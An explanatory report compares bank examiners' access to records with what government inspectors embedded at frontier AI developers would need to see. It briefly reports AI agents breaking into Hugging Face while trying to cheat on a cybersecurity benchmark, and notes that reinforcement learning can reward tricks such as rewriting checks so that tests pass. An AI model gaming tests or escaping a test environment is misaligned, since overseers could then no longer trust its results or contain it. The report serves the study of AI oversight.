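# What embedded government inspectors would need to see at frontier AI developers

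## Inspectors, developers and the stages of building a model

An embedded inspector is a government official who works inside one company on a standing basis and has a right to see its non-public information. Large banks have had such officials on their premises for decades, and several proposals would now place them in frontier AI developers, the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) classes a system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. An embedded evaluator also works inside the developer, but is in a much weaker position because he or she comes from a private organisation, has no government power and is there by the developer's agreement.

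What an inspector could usefully ask for depends on which records exist. Building a model produces many records, most of which never leave the company, and some reveal much more than others.

### From plan to release

In the planning stage, staff decide how large a model will be, which data it will learn from, and how many chips its training can use and for how long. They usually train a series of small models first to forecast how well the large one will perform. This stage produces budgets, allocations of computing power, lists of data sources, the forecasts, and a memo or minutes recording the approval. These records are useful to inspectors mostly because they exist before the model can be tested.

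The next stage is pretraining. The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, used to predict what comes next in a piece of text. A program feeds it text from an enormous collection, compares each prediction with the actual continuation, and adjusts the weights to make the correct continuation slightly more likely. This takes weeks or months on thousands of chips. Any computation that produces or changes a model is called a training run.

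During pretraining, the program saves copies of the model at intervals, called checkpoints, so that engineers can return to an earlier version if chips fail or the run goes wrong. Engineers can also test a checkpoint to measure the model's abilities well before training ends. Pretraining also produces curves of the prediction error over time, logs of faults and restarts, a record of the training data, and the engineers' running notes, which often contain the only explanation of odd events.

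A pretrained model continues text. To make it carry out tasks, developers train it with reinforcement learning in environments, which are tasks that are scored automatically. An environment for programming might contain faulty software and a set of checks. The model tries to repair the fault, and it scores one if every check passes and zero if any fails. It makes many attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. This procedure does not distinguish a real repair from a trick that gets the checks to pass without one, such as rewriting the checks, so training also reinforces any tricks that score well. The scoring code may therefore be among the more informative records that a developer holds.

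A transcript is the full record of what a model wrote, reasoned and did in one task during training, testing or use, including the instruction, every command and every result. It usually includes the chain of thought, the text in which the model works through a problem before it answers or acts. The chain of thought may contain an explicit plan to cheat, but it is an imperfect guide because a model can reach an answer for reasons the text never mentions. Reinforcement learning produces more transcripts than any staff could read, so developers use other models to search them, and an inspector would have to rely on the same kind of search.

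Internal testing overlaps with the earlier stages, since staff can test checkpoints, but serious testing begins once there is a candidate for release. Staff test whether the model could help somebody make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and whether it stays within its instructions. They compare the results with the developer's published safety framework, which sets out the risks the developer tests for and what it will do at each level of risk.

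Those results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort testers put into bringing out all that a model can do. Testers can give the model better tools, clearer instructions, more time or more tries, and they can switch off its safeguards. If a model succeeds at a particular break-in 5 percent of the time on a single try, its chance of at least one success in twenty independent tries is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. Both figures are accurate, and a framework's threshold could easily lie between them. A score is therefore of little use to an inspector without the settings and transcripts behind it. Testing produces these records, along with the runs that staff discarded and earlier drafts of their conclusions.

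By this time the developer's own staff and systems may already be using the model. This is called internal deployment, and it can happen whether or not the company ever releases the model. The model may write code, run experiments or help train its successor. Brundage and colleagues point out that harm can arise from a model that never reaches an external product. The records from this stage are lists of who and what may use the model and with which permissions, transcripts of its work, and alerts from any monitoring the company runs. They also include logs of incidents and near misses, though these logs can begin at any stage. An incident is an event in which a model or its safeguards failed and harm or a breach followed. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident if a safeguard or luck had not prevented it.

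Release produces a decision paper, the settings of the product's safeguards and a system card, which is a published summary of the tests. Usage logs, complaints and reports of abuse follow. Customers first use the model at this stage, after the developer has made most of the choices that shaped it. The stages overlap, so while customers try one version, its successor may be in training or in internal use. David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, said in the Associated Press's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls*, "The time between model generations is measured in weeks."

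### Test, audit, report and supervision

Outside scrutiny of a developer can mean four rather different things, and public debate tends to run them together.

A test gives a model or checkpoint a set of tasks and measures what it does. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, recently tested how well Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 could speed up AI research and development. In its summary, METR explicitly set aside whether the model's behaviour follows its intended goals and constraints, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A test can legitimately be this narrow, but readers go wrong when they treat its result as showing that the model is safe in general.

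An audit compares a company's claims and practices with a standard. Brundage and colleagues want a private profession of frontier AI auditors who can interview staff and have secure access to model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power and governance records. They define four levels of assurance and describe the first as the peak of current practice. At that level, auditors rely heavily on what the company supplies and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the fourth, auditors could rule out materially significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the upper two levels are not yet feasible, technically or organisationally.

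A report is a document that the company writes and files on certain dates or after certain events. A law or agreement sets its contents in advance, and the official who receives it gets the required information in the company's words.

Supervision combines a right to non-public information with discretion over what to ask for and how to respond. Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, takes the idea from banking. His supervisors could read internal documents, observe meetings, interview employees at all levels and ask for more when something looked wrong. They could then respond with informal advice, a demand for changes or a delay to a launch. The law would prohibit companies from certain activities, such as training a model above a certain amount of computing power, unless they submitted to supervision. Companies would still send regular reports, which supervisors would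 use as a starting point for questions. Supervisors can do much of this from their own offices, whereas an embedded inspector is a supervisor based on the developer's premises.

One case shows the differences between the four. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, models that use tools and run commands over many steps, had broken into Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform. Tom's Guide reports that the agents were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. The breach began in an internal evaluation that prompted models to attempt advanced exploitation, and it involved a model OpenAI had not released, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

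A tester with only the finished product would very probably have missed the danger. OpenAI found that its agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by more than a factor of 100 when they ran with the production ChatGPT set-up. A tester with access to the unreleased model, with safeguards off, might have measured its hacking skill well enough and still learned nothing about whether OpenAI's test environment could contain the model.

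An auditor had a better chance, because a security standard ought to cover the isolation of test environments. Much would depend on whether this standard did, and on whether the auditor tested the isolation or only read a description of it. Timing matters too, since an audit that closed in June is weak evidence about an evaluation that staff set up in July. Brundage and colleagues accept that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, so they want automated monitoring and reviews after major changes as well as periodic visits.

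Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to report covered incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. But the bill covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming is a deliberate attack on a system to find its weak points), and only systems offered to third parties. The Hugging Face breach seems to meet neither condition, so the bill might not have required a report. A wider definition would fix that, but the department would still receive the report after the break-in.

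A supervisor could have asked for the evaluation plan beforehand, the transcripts during the run and the name of whoever approved it, and could have stopped the evaluation if it had the power. No regulator has tested this at a frontier developer, and someone would have had to pick out one evaluation among a great many and understand the transcripts in time. Wills also acknowledges that officials may become deferential towards an industry that can pay them far more than the state does, that discretion can become arbitrary, and that a regulator with access to company secrets becomes a target for hackers. Supervision still has a narrow but important advantage, because a supervisor can insist on a record that nobody at the company thought to offer. An auditor with deep access might ask for the same record, but under a contract that the company also signed.

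### Who is inside in late 2026

As of early December 2026, no government is publicly known to have inspectors stationed at a frontier developer. The United States instead has a testing centre in the Commerce Department, which works mainly on cyber, biological and chemical risks. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May to give the centre access to their models before release, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements. Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* that the centre had completed more than 40 assessments by then.

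All of this is voluntary, and the centre is in poor shape. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's preferred term for AI. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, and its officials have recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials in the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The centre could hardly supply embedded inspectors next month.

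An executive order of 2 June tells agencies to design a framework under which developers may give the government a model up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. A bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler would make the review compulsory. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency the model itself and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government. Brundage and colleagues worry instead that government alone may lack the expertise and agility needed.

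Congress may also act on incident reporting and audits. After the November elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers, Representative Lori Trahan was reworking her FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting and add audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. These changes would strengthen legal oversight of developers but would still fall short of placing government inspectors inside the companies.

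Outsiders who do work inside AI developers are there because the developers invited them. Anthropic has named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. OpenAI has begun a pilot with staff from four outside organisations, if the second-hand account in Pravda.ru's *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits* is right.

Such arrangements now have a loose political framework, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. It is 308 words long and has no legal force. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, which had agreed to government testing in May, attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign.

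The text, which ANI's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes at length, asks each company for four layers of controls and audits:

1. internal controls that monitor the capabilities and alignment of models during training and deployment, and that keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways;
2. an internal team that makes sure those controls work and that the company fixes any faults;
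3. an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended";
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and sees that the company acts on them.

The companies have since promised to put the internal teams and outside auditors in place by the end of 2026, and the White House expects the board committees to meet by 31 January 2027. Both dates come from a single report, iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026).

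The Accord's one real strength is that its first layer covers training, which a test of a finished product cannot examine. Its third layer is an audit in the sense above, but a weak one, because the auditor checks controls against what the company intended. A control that nobody meant to extend to test environments could therefore pass even if a model escaped from one. Business Standard's *US AI accord* observed that the Accord also sets up no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method. The auditors' findings go to the company's own board committee, and none of the four layers gives a public official the right to read them or specifies which records the auditor may open.

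## What bank examiners receive

Officials who supervise large American banks have the right that the Accord leaves out, and it covers almost every record a bank keeps. A large bank usually has two federal supervisors. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the Treasury, supervises the national bank, which takes deposits and makes loans. The Federal Reserve supervises the holding company, which owns the bank and often other financial businesses.

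### The right of access

An old and very broad statute, printed in the Federal Reserve's *Section 21. Bank Examinations*, lets an examiner of a national bank make "a thorough examination of all the affairs of the bank" and question its officers and agents under oath. The statute doesn't limit the examiner to a list of records, so a bank can't withhold a new kind of document on the grounds that Congress didn't foresee it.

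For holding companies, the Bank Holding Company Act of 1956 authorises the Federal Reserve to collect the information it needs. The best account of what this means in practice is *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions*, by Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues (2017). They worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervised most of the largest firms, and drew on its staff records up to 2014. The New York Fed's teams could request any report or data a firm produced. They also had access to the firms' internal reporting systems, so they received a great deal of information without a special request. Eisenbach and colleagues describe this work but deliberately don't judge whether it succeeds.

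It is disputed whether examiners' right to see a bank's documents covers letters and advice from its lawyers, which privilege normally protects from compelled disclosure. According to JD Supra, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and two other agencies hold that a 2006 federal statute provides for disclosure to them anyway. The statute says that a bank that gives its regulator a privileged document keeps the privilege against everyone else, such as a shareholder who sues. Claiming that the bank must hand over the document goes further. *Banking Regulators’ Examination Authority Does Not Override Attorney-Client Privilege*, by Cleary Gottlieb and six other law firms, rejects that claim, arguing that the government needs an explicit exception before it can compel privileged material. The firms advise banks, so they have an interest, but the question does seem to be unsettled. A law on AI inspectors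 would have to settle whether they can demand privileged material, because a developer that has its lawyers investigate an incident may be able to claim privilege over what they find.

### From standard returns to the loan file

The shallowest records are the standard returns, which every bank of a certain kind files on the same form with the same definitions. One return collects detailed data on when a bank's assets and debts fall due. Specialists at the New York Fed use it to spot changes in the bank's ability to meet sudden withdrawals. The common definitions let examiners compare banks, but examiners can't use a return to find risks that the form doesn't cover.

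Examiners therefore also read management information, the reports that a bank's own managers use to follow its business. These arrive daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly, and contain detailed figures on performance, exposures and internal controls. The bank designs the measures for its own use, so they fit its business better than a standard form does, but they are harder to compare with another bank's. Eisenbach and colleagues say the volume of reports is a challenge for the teams, who look mainly for changes and new developments. This is sensible, but examiners can easily miss a danger that has been in the reports for years.

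Examiners are particularly interested in papers for senior managers, the board and its committees, because these show what the people in charge knew when they made a decision. An examiner who also has the underlying reports can see what was left out of the board paper. For example, a trading desk may have recorded nine breaches of a limit in a month while the directors read that risk was "within appetite".

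A bank's internal audit department checks the work of the other departments. Its reports are useful largely because of the work papers behind them, which record the items the auditors tested, how they chose them and what they found. *Large Bank Supervision* (2018), the OCC's manual for its examiners, requires them to review internal audit's work papers in every examination cycle, though the lead examiner may limit how many to read. Examiners typically open the outside audit firm's work papers only if internal audit has serious problems or if questions arise about the outside audit, and they need approval first.

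Examiners also receive validation reports on a bank's models, the formulas or programs that estimate things such as how likely a borrower is to default. For each report, someone who didn't build the model checks its data, its assumptions and the accuracy of its past estimates. In 2014 the New York Fed had the equivalent of 27 full-time staff working on model risk.

Examiners also choose some of the loans and trades underlying these reports and go through the files, a practice called transaction testing. They can use what the OCC calls verification procedures, which test whether an asset exists and whether the bank has recorded it properly. As a last resort, they can write to a customer to ask whether the bank's record of a loan is right. This is rare and requires a deputy comptroller's approval. It is the only one of these steps that brings in evidence from outside the bank, since the bank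 compiles even the loan files.

Besides reading documents, examiners meet and interview people at the bank. The head of a New York Fed team meets the chief executive and directors, the team's financial analysts meet the chief financial officer, and its risk specialists meet internal auditors and the chief risk officer's staff. Some meetings have no agenda. A typical question, according to Eisenbach and colleagues, is "How did you get comfortable with that decision?" Team members often ask several people the same question, because inconsistent answers can signal trouble.

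### The team and its year

In 2014 the New York Fed assigned 8 to 21 people directly to each of the largest firms, 12 on average. Specialists in risks such as credit or liquidity added about nine more. The OCC separately assigns examiners full time to the largest banks under an examiner-in-charge. Even combined, these teams are small compared with the very largest banks, which employ more than 200,000 people. They may be weaker now, because the agencies have lost experienced examiners to layoffs, retirements and voluntary departures, according to Mondaq's *2025 Wrap-Up Of Supervisory Changes At Federal Banking Agencies*.

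Team members can normally stay with one firm for no more than five years, so they don't come to share its view of itself. Completed terms for team heads averaged only about 2.3 years, which is a short time to learn how a giant bank works.

Examiners also don't have to work inside the bank. The New York Fed's teams for the largest firms used to spend about 90 percent of their hours on site. By 2014 this had fallen to about 55 percent, and the New York Fed was moving the teams permanently into its own offices, because remote access to the banks' systems had become much easier and managers wanted the analysts to be more independent. A review commissioned by the OCC also advised moving resident examiners out of the biggest banks, American Banker reported. Under the OCC's manual, however, examiners still work full time at the largest banks. At least for banks, access to records seems to matter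 more than working on site.

The year begins with an assessment of the firm's main risks, which the team head uses to write a supervision plan. The New York Fed doesn't show this plan to the firm, whereas the OCC discusses its strategy with the bank's managers. Most of the work is routine. In 2014, the equivalent of 189 staff covered the New York Fed's largest firms. Of these, 113 were on regular monitoring and other tasks, including some that weren't supervision. Another 30 worked on reviews across several firms, 25 on formal examinations of single firms, and 21 on less formal inquiries into particular concerns.

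A formal examination starts with a letter telling the bank what the examiners want to see. The team writes a memo on the questions it means to answer, does the testing, presents the results at a meeting and sends a report. The OCC's examiners also update their view of each large bank every quarter, generally within 55 days of the quarter's end. Their work over a 12-month cycle makes up the full examination the law requires. The bank gets a rating from 1 (best) to 5 at least once a year.

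When examiners find a fault, they usually issue a "matter requiring attention", a confidential written demand that the bank correct it. The largest firms supervised by the New York Fed received about 1,340 of these between January 2011 and November 2014. Those closed by the end of that period had taken 1.4 years on average.

### Why examiners start with risk management

Examiners first ask how the bank finds, measures, limits and reports its risks, and then sample the risks themselves. The OCC has them judge the quantity of risk separately from the quality of risk management, because banks profit by taking risks and a large risk is not a fault if the bank controls it well.

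Examiners focus on a bank's processes rather than reviewing every loan, partly because twenty people can't read a million loan files. The Federal Reserve also wants the bank to manage its own risks, and a bank whose examiners approved every loan could blame them for the bad ones. Finally, a faulty process does more damage than a single faulty loan, because it keeps producing bad loans.

Examiners then sample loan files to test whether the process works as the bank claims. Suppose that 5 percent of the files carry a wrong credit rating. A random sample of 60 has about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of including at least one, so a small team can detect a common fault by checking few files. But if a single loan among 10,000 is fraudulent, the same sample has only a 0.6 percent chance of including it. Examiners therefore pick many files based on apparent risk, and depend on the bank's own controls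 to catch most of the rare cases. An inspector at an AI developer would face a harder version of this problem, since the transcript that matters may be one in several million.

The danger of this approach is that examiners may give a bank credit for good paperwork while its bad loans accumulate. The OCC addresses this with independent testing in proportion to the risks that examiners find. The agencies' current leaders think examiners had focused far too much on paperwork, and since 2025 they have changed what examiners look for.

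### What changed in 2025 and 2026

By September 2025, US bank regulators had postponed, narrowed or cancelled some examinations, according to anonymous industry executives cited in Reuters' *US regulators cancel bank exams as Trump rollback gathers pace* (2025). Most of these examinations concerned side issues such as climate risk, but three of the executives said examiners were also narrowing the scope of their work, including on some critical banking issues.

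In new principles published in November, the Federal Reserve told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and not be distracted by processes and documentation. Trade groups praised the principles, and the previous head of supervision criticised them (Sweet, 2025). Michelle Bowman, the current head, argued in the Federal Reserve's announcement (2025) that the change sharpens supervision without narrowing it.

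The April 2026 version, *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026), goes further. It requires examiners to accept internal audit's conclusion that the bank has fixed a fault, unless the bank has no satisfactory internal audit or internal audit hasn't checked the fix. Examiners must also not test whether the fix lasts, which in 2014 was a key question in deciding whether to close a matter. Reviews that compare several large banks now require a senior official to find that their benefits outweigh their costs. Where another agency is a bank's main supervisor, Federal Reserve staff must rely on that agency's examination if they reasonably can.

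The OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation followed with a binding rule on 27 August. It took effect on 2 November, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026). Examiners can now issue a matter requiring attention only if a bank has broken a law or regulation, or if a practice both departs from generally accepted standards of prudent operation and is reasonably likely to do material harm to the bank's finances or to the deposit insurance fund. For lesser weaknesses they can offer an observation, which the bank may ignore, as National Law Review's *OCC and FDIC Finalize Rules to Refocus Bank Supervision* explains. The OCC revised its examination manuals at the same time, according to Crowell's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026), so some of the procedures in its older manual may have changed.

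These measures leave examiners' right to see records intact, but they affect which records examiners are likely to request and what they can make a bank do about the contents. Anyone who wants to copy bank supervision for AI should therefore say which version they mean. The narrower version depends on a shared idea of financial harm, measured by capital and liquidity, and AI developers have no equivalent measure of danger. An inspector who could act only on proven material harm would very often have to wait until an incident had occurred.

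### One loan, from the boardroom to the file

To see how the records work together, suppose a bank has lent $40 billion against commercial property. The quarterly risk report to its board lists $800 million of this as problem loans, or 2 percent, which is below the board's limit of 3 percent.

The examiner then reads the monthly report for the head of property lending. It divides the same loans by type and city and shows that the bank has given many owners of office buildings more time to repay, which the board's report left out. Giving borrowers more time is often reasonable, but it can also hide the fact that a loan is failing.

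The examiner asks for the full list of office loans and sorts it herself. She picks 40 loans whose repayment dates the bank extended in the past year without changing the credit rating. Because the bank had no part in the choice, it couldn't have prepared these files in advance.

Before opening the files, the examiner reads internal audit's latest report on the department, in which the auditors found the ratings satisfactory. Their work papers show that they checked each file for a signed annual review but did not check whether the figures in the review were up to date.

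One of the 40 files covers an $80 million loan on an office tower. When the bank made the loan, the building earned $9 million a year after expenses and the owner's loan payments were $6 million, so income covered payments 1.5 times. The bank still bases its rating on that figure. But a recent tenant list in the file shows that the largest tenant has left. With the remaining rents, the building earns $5.4 million a year, only 0.9 times the payments. Unless the owner has another reliable source of money, this is a problem loan.

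The examiner interviews the loan officer and the credit officer separately. The loan officer says the owner has promised to put in cash. The credit officer has never heard of the promise, and there is nothing about it in the file.

She then recalculates the bank's total for problem loans. Ten of the 40 loans have the same fault, and together they come to $600 million. Problem loans are therefore at least $1.4 billion, or 3.5 percent of the total, and the bank has been over its board's limit without the directors knowing. She can't assume that a quarter of all office loans have the fault, because she picked the 40 for looking suspicious. A few years ago she could probably have demanded a correction based on the outdated reviews alone. Now she would also have to show that the practice could reasonably be expected to do the bank material financial harm.

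At each step she used a record that the level above had summarised, and a standard return would have repeated the 2 percent.

### The nearest records at an AI developer

Much of this chain exists at an AI developer too. A decision paper on a release summarises test results, which in turn summarise transcripts, and an inspector could trace the paper back to the transcripts much as the examiner did. It would be harder to judge how much the problems found in them should matter to the release decision. The examiner can add up the value of misrated loans and compare it with a limit, but developers and officials have no agreed way to add up ten alarming transcripts.

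In the table, "none" means that developers have no equivalent to the bank record, and "partial" often means that a record exists but is new, voluntary or different at each company.

| What the bank examiner receives | Nearest record at an AI developer | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Standard returns with common definitions | System cards, for which each developer chooses its own tests and format | None |
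| Capital and liquidity figures, which show how much loss a bank could absorb | No agreed measure of how serious a failure the safeguards could absorb | None |
| Daily, weekly and monthly management information | Training curves, fault logs and alerts from monitoring | Close |
| Board and committee papers | Decision papers on releases, and papers for the board committees that the Accord asks for | Partial |
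| Internal audit reports and work papers | Reports by the Accord's internal teams | Partial |
| Model validation reports | Evaluation results with their settings, and reports by outside testers | Partial |
| Database of losses from fraud, errors and failed systems | Logs of incidents and near misses | Partial |
| Full list of loans with their ratings | Lists of training runs, checkpoints and internal deployments | Partial |
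| Loan file | Transcript, with the task's instructions and scoring code | Close |
| Confirmation from the borrower | Logs held by outsiders, such as a cloud provider or a platform that a model attacked | Partial |
| Interviews, under oath if necessary | Interviews with staff, by agreement or in a formal investigation | Partial |
| Earlier examination reports and ratings | No government examiner has yet written any | None |

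## What examiners' access revealed and missed at banks

Economists still disagree about how much this access achieves. Examiners have an almost unlimited right to see a bank's records, but banks under their supervision have still failed. *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026) summarises the criticism that supervisors have failed to see risks and rein them in, and that their leniency and delay have made crises more expensive.

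The effect of supervision is hard to measure. Supervisors spend the most time on the riskiest banks, so a simple comparison of heavily and lightly supervised banks would make supervision look harmful. The best studies use cases in which some banks got more or less supervision for reasons unrelated to their condition.

### Two supervisors for 500 lenders

In September 1983 the Federal Home Loan Bank for five southern states moved its headquarters from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas. It supervised savings and loan associations, which took deposits and traditionally lent them out as home mortgages. The move was hasty and the relocation packages were poor, so 37 of the 48 people in the supervision division resigned. Only two field supervisors stayed, and they split responsibility for almost 500 lenders. In the later years of the savings and loan crisis, a supervisor was normally responsible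 for no more than three lenders.

*The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) treats the move as a natural experiment. It compares the district's federally chartered lenders, about 170 in all, with those in the rest of the country, which followed the same federal rules but kept their supervisors. After the move, the affected lenders raised the share of their assets in risky property investments by an average of about 3.5 percentage points more than the others, adjusting for local economic conditions and the lenders' own finances. By the end of 1985 the gap was over 7 points. The affected lenders also grew 15 to 21 percent faster.

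The loss of supervision very probably caused the extra risk-taking. Falling oil prices are an obvious alternative explanation, since much of the district depended on oil, but lenders in Arkansas, which produced little oil, also took more risk than those in neighbouring Missouri. Similar commercial banks in the district, which had a different supervisor, showed no significant change. Kandrac and Schlusche roughly estimate that the loss of supervision led to 24 extra failures and cost the deposit insurance fund about $5.4 billion.

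The most useful evidence on access comes from the lenders' standard filings. The affected lenders looked safer because their reported capital rose by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points of assets relative to the others. But they had padded it with accounting items such as goodwill and deferred losses, and without these their capital fell by about one percentage point. Kandrac and Schlusche worked this out from filings the regulator already had, but the regulator had almost nobody left to analyze them.

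It is harder to say whether the district suffered from a loss of access or of enforcement, because the system divided the work between two groups. Examiners, employed from Washington, checked the lenders' books for technical compliance but weren't allowed to judge what a loan was worth or ask for a correction. Supervisors did both. The move mainly removed supervisors, although examinations also fell by 28 percent and many shrank to visits of less than a day. The regulator went on collecting records with hardly anyone who could judge them or respond. Kandrac and Schlusche can't show how much of the damage came from losing the supervisors' judgement and how much from losing their power to enforce.

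At the beginning of 1986, the other districts lent 250 staff for six intensive weeks. Many lenders got their first full examination in two or three years, and the growth in risky investments stopped. The visiting staff had no previous knowledge of these lenders, so inspectors apparently don't need years at a company to have an effect. But they also had the power to act. Enforcement actions rose 76 percent over the previous year, and staff made more than 500 criminal referrals, so some lenders may have stopped out of fear, regardless of what the visiting staff found.

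### Distance

Banks receive less supervision when a regulator closes a local office and a more distant one takes over. Gopalan, Kalda and Manela (2017), in *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage*, traced the OCC's field offices through three decades of its internal telephone directories. The OCC tended to close a small office when a larger one nearby was losing business, so the closures probably had little to do with the banks the small office supervised.

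After a closure, those banks' capital ratios fell by 3.7 percent relative to other banks in the same metropolitan area, equivalent to a drop from 8 percent of assets to about 7.7 percent. The banks also raised dividends by 10 percent, paying out money that could have absorbed losses. Two to three years later, failures rose by roughly three to five per 10,000 banks in each quarter. These effects are modest, but they reversed when the OCC opened an office, and state-chartered banks in the same places showed no effect.

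The OCC's headquarters could see capital ratios falling in the standard returns, but nobody stopped the decline. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Does Local Supervision Affect Banks' Risk Taking?* (2017), Gopalan and colleagues point to "soft information", which an examiner learns from frequent dealings with a bank and which its accounts don't capture well. Local supervisors often made banks hold far more capital than the legal minimum, and would have needed such knowledge to decide how much more. A ratio that is adequate for a bank with sound loans can be much too low for one with doubtful loans, and the ratio in the return doesn't show which kind of loans a bank has.

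The closures had no significant effect on the number of formal enforcement actions. This suggests that they mostly removed informal pressure, which depended on what supervisors knew. But it isn't clear evidence that access matters, because if banks take more risk and the number of enforcement actions stays the same, enforcement has in effect become more lenient.

Lim, Hagendorff and Armitage found much the same pattern in *The Effects of Regulatory Office Closures on Bank Behavior*. Banks that lost their local office lent more and took more risk, then had larger loan losses and failed more often in the 2008–09 crisis. Nearby supervisors had made banks set money aside for bad loans sooner and had restricted large payouts, which required both knowledge and the power to insist. Their advice, which required only knowledge, had also improved banks' returns for the risk they took.

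These results complicate the case for moving examiners out of banks, as the New York Fed did. In the 2021 version of their paper, Gopalan and colleagues conclude that switching from onsite to offsite supervision can increase risk. They had also found that the effect held throughout the period, even as information technology improved. However, they studied office closures, which sometimes added a long drive between examiners and a bank, rather than a resident team that moved to its own headquarters and kept its access to the bank's systems. Remote access is probably a good substitute for reading records onsite, but a poorer one for regular conversations with the staff.

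### Extra attention

In *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2016) looked for banks that got more supervisory attention than their risks alone would explain. The Federal Reserve divides the country into twelve districts, whose boundaries date from 1913, and each district's staff concentrate on its largest banks. A medium-sized bank may therefore be among the top five in one district while an almost identical bank ranks eleventh in another. Staff time records from 2006 to 2014 show that the largest banks in each district received more than twice the hours that their size, complexity, condition and ratings would predict.

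Hirtle and colleagues matched each top bank with two similar banks that ranked lower in other districts, using data from 1991 to 2014. The share of loans in serious arrears was about a quarter lower at the top banks, though this difference is only marginally significant. The evidence on earnings is stronger. The top banks' earnings varied only 60 percent as much as those of their matches. Both gaps were wider in downturns, and the top banks were no less profitable and grew no more slowly. Hirtle and colleagues estimate that 20 percent more supervisory hours goes with 9 to 10 percent lower earnings volatility.

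The two groups had similar capital ratios and amounts of assets that the rules count as risky. An official who looked only at those measures would have seen no benefit from the extra hours. The benefit appeared later, in how the loans performed.

An hour in the time records may have been spent reading, interviewing or pressing the bank to change something, so the study can't separate the effect of access from that of enforcement. Hirtle and colleagues suggest that supervisors' attention gives a bank's own risk managers more weight in internal arguments, but they don't test this. They also worked at the New York Fed, which has an interest in the answer. More importantly, the largest banks drop out of the comparison because no similar bank ranks lower elsewhere. The largest top-ranked bank with a match had just under $100 billion in assets, while the largest American bank had $2.6 trillion.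 The study therefore has almost no evidence on giant banks with big dedicated teams, which are the nearest model for embedded inspectors at AI developers.

Together, the studies give good evidence that supervision reduces risk at ordinary banks. None of them separates the effect of examiners' access from the effect of their power to act, because no regulator has given one group full access with no power and another group the power to act without any access. Finding out what access contributes requires tracing specific records through individual failures.

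### Three failures

An outside official can miss a danger that a company's own records reveal in three ways:

- **Not supplied.** The inspector never gets the record, or gets it too late or in a misleading form.
- **Not understood.** The inspector has the record but doesn't see what it means.
- **Not acted on.** The inspector sees what it means, and the regulator does too little or does it too late.

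A record that an inspector could have opened but never did is harder to classify. If the inspector knew it existed, it belongs under "not understood", because the inspector needed more time, more colleagues or better search tools rather than a wider right of access. If the company never disclosed that the record existed, it belongs under "not supplied", even if the inspector had a legal right to see it.

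Investigators can sort most cases with four dates: when the company made the record, when inspectors could open it, when one of them understood what it meant and when the regulator responded. A long gap between one date and the next shows where the process broke down, and each gap needs a different remedy. A law that gives inspectors more documents, for example, can lengthen the gap between access and understanding, because inspectors have more to search through to find the important page.

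The savings and loan regulator lacked people who could interpret the returns lenders had already filed and then make a lender stop what it was doing, so more returns would not have helped.

### The London Whale

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, lost more than $6 billion on derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. The trades became known as the "London Whale," the nickname of the trader, who held huge positions. A Senate subcommittee conducted more than 50 interviews, reviewed 90,000 documents and published a 301-page report in March 2013. It found that the bank had dismissed internal warnings and misled regulators and investors about the scope of the losses, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Senate Panel Says JPMorgan Misled Regulators and Investors*.

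In February 2012, one of the bank's own risk measures projected that the trades could lose $6.3 billion. A key risk manager dismissed the figure as "garbage", but it proved close to the actual loss.

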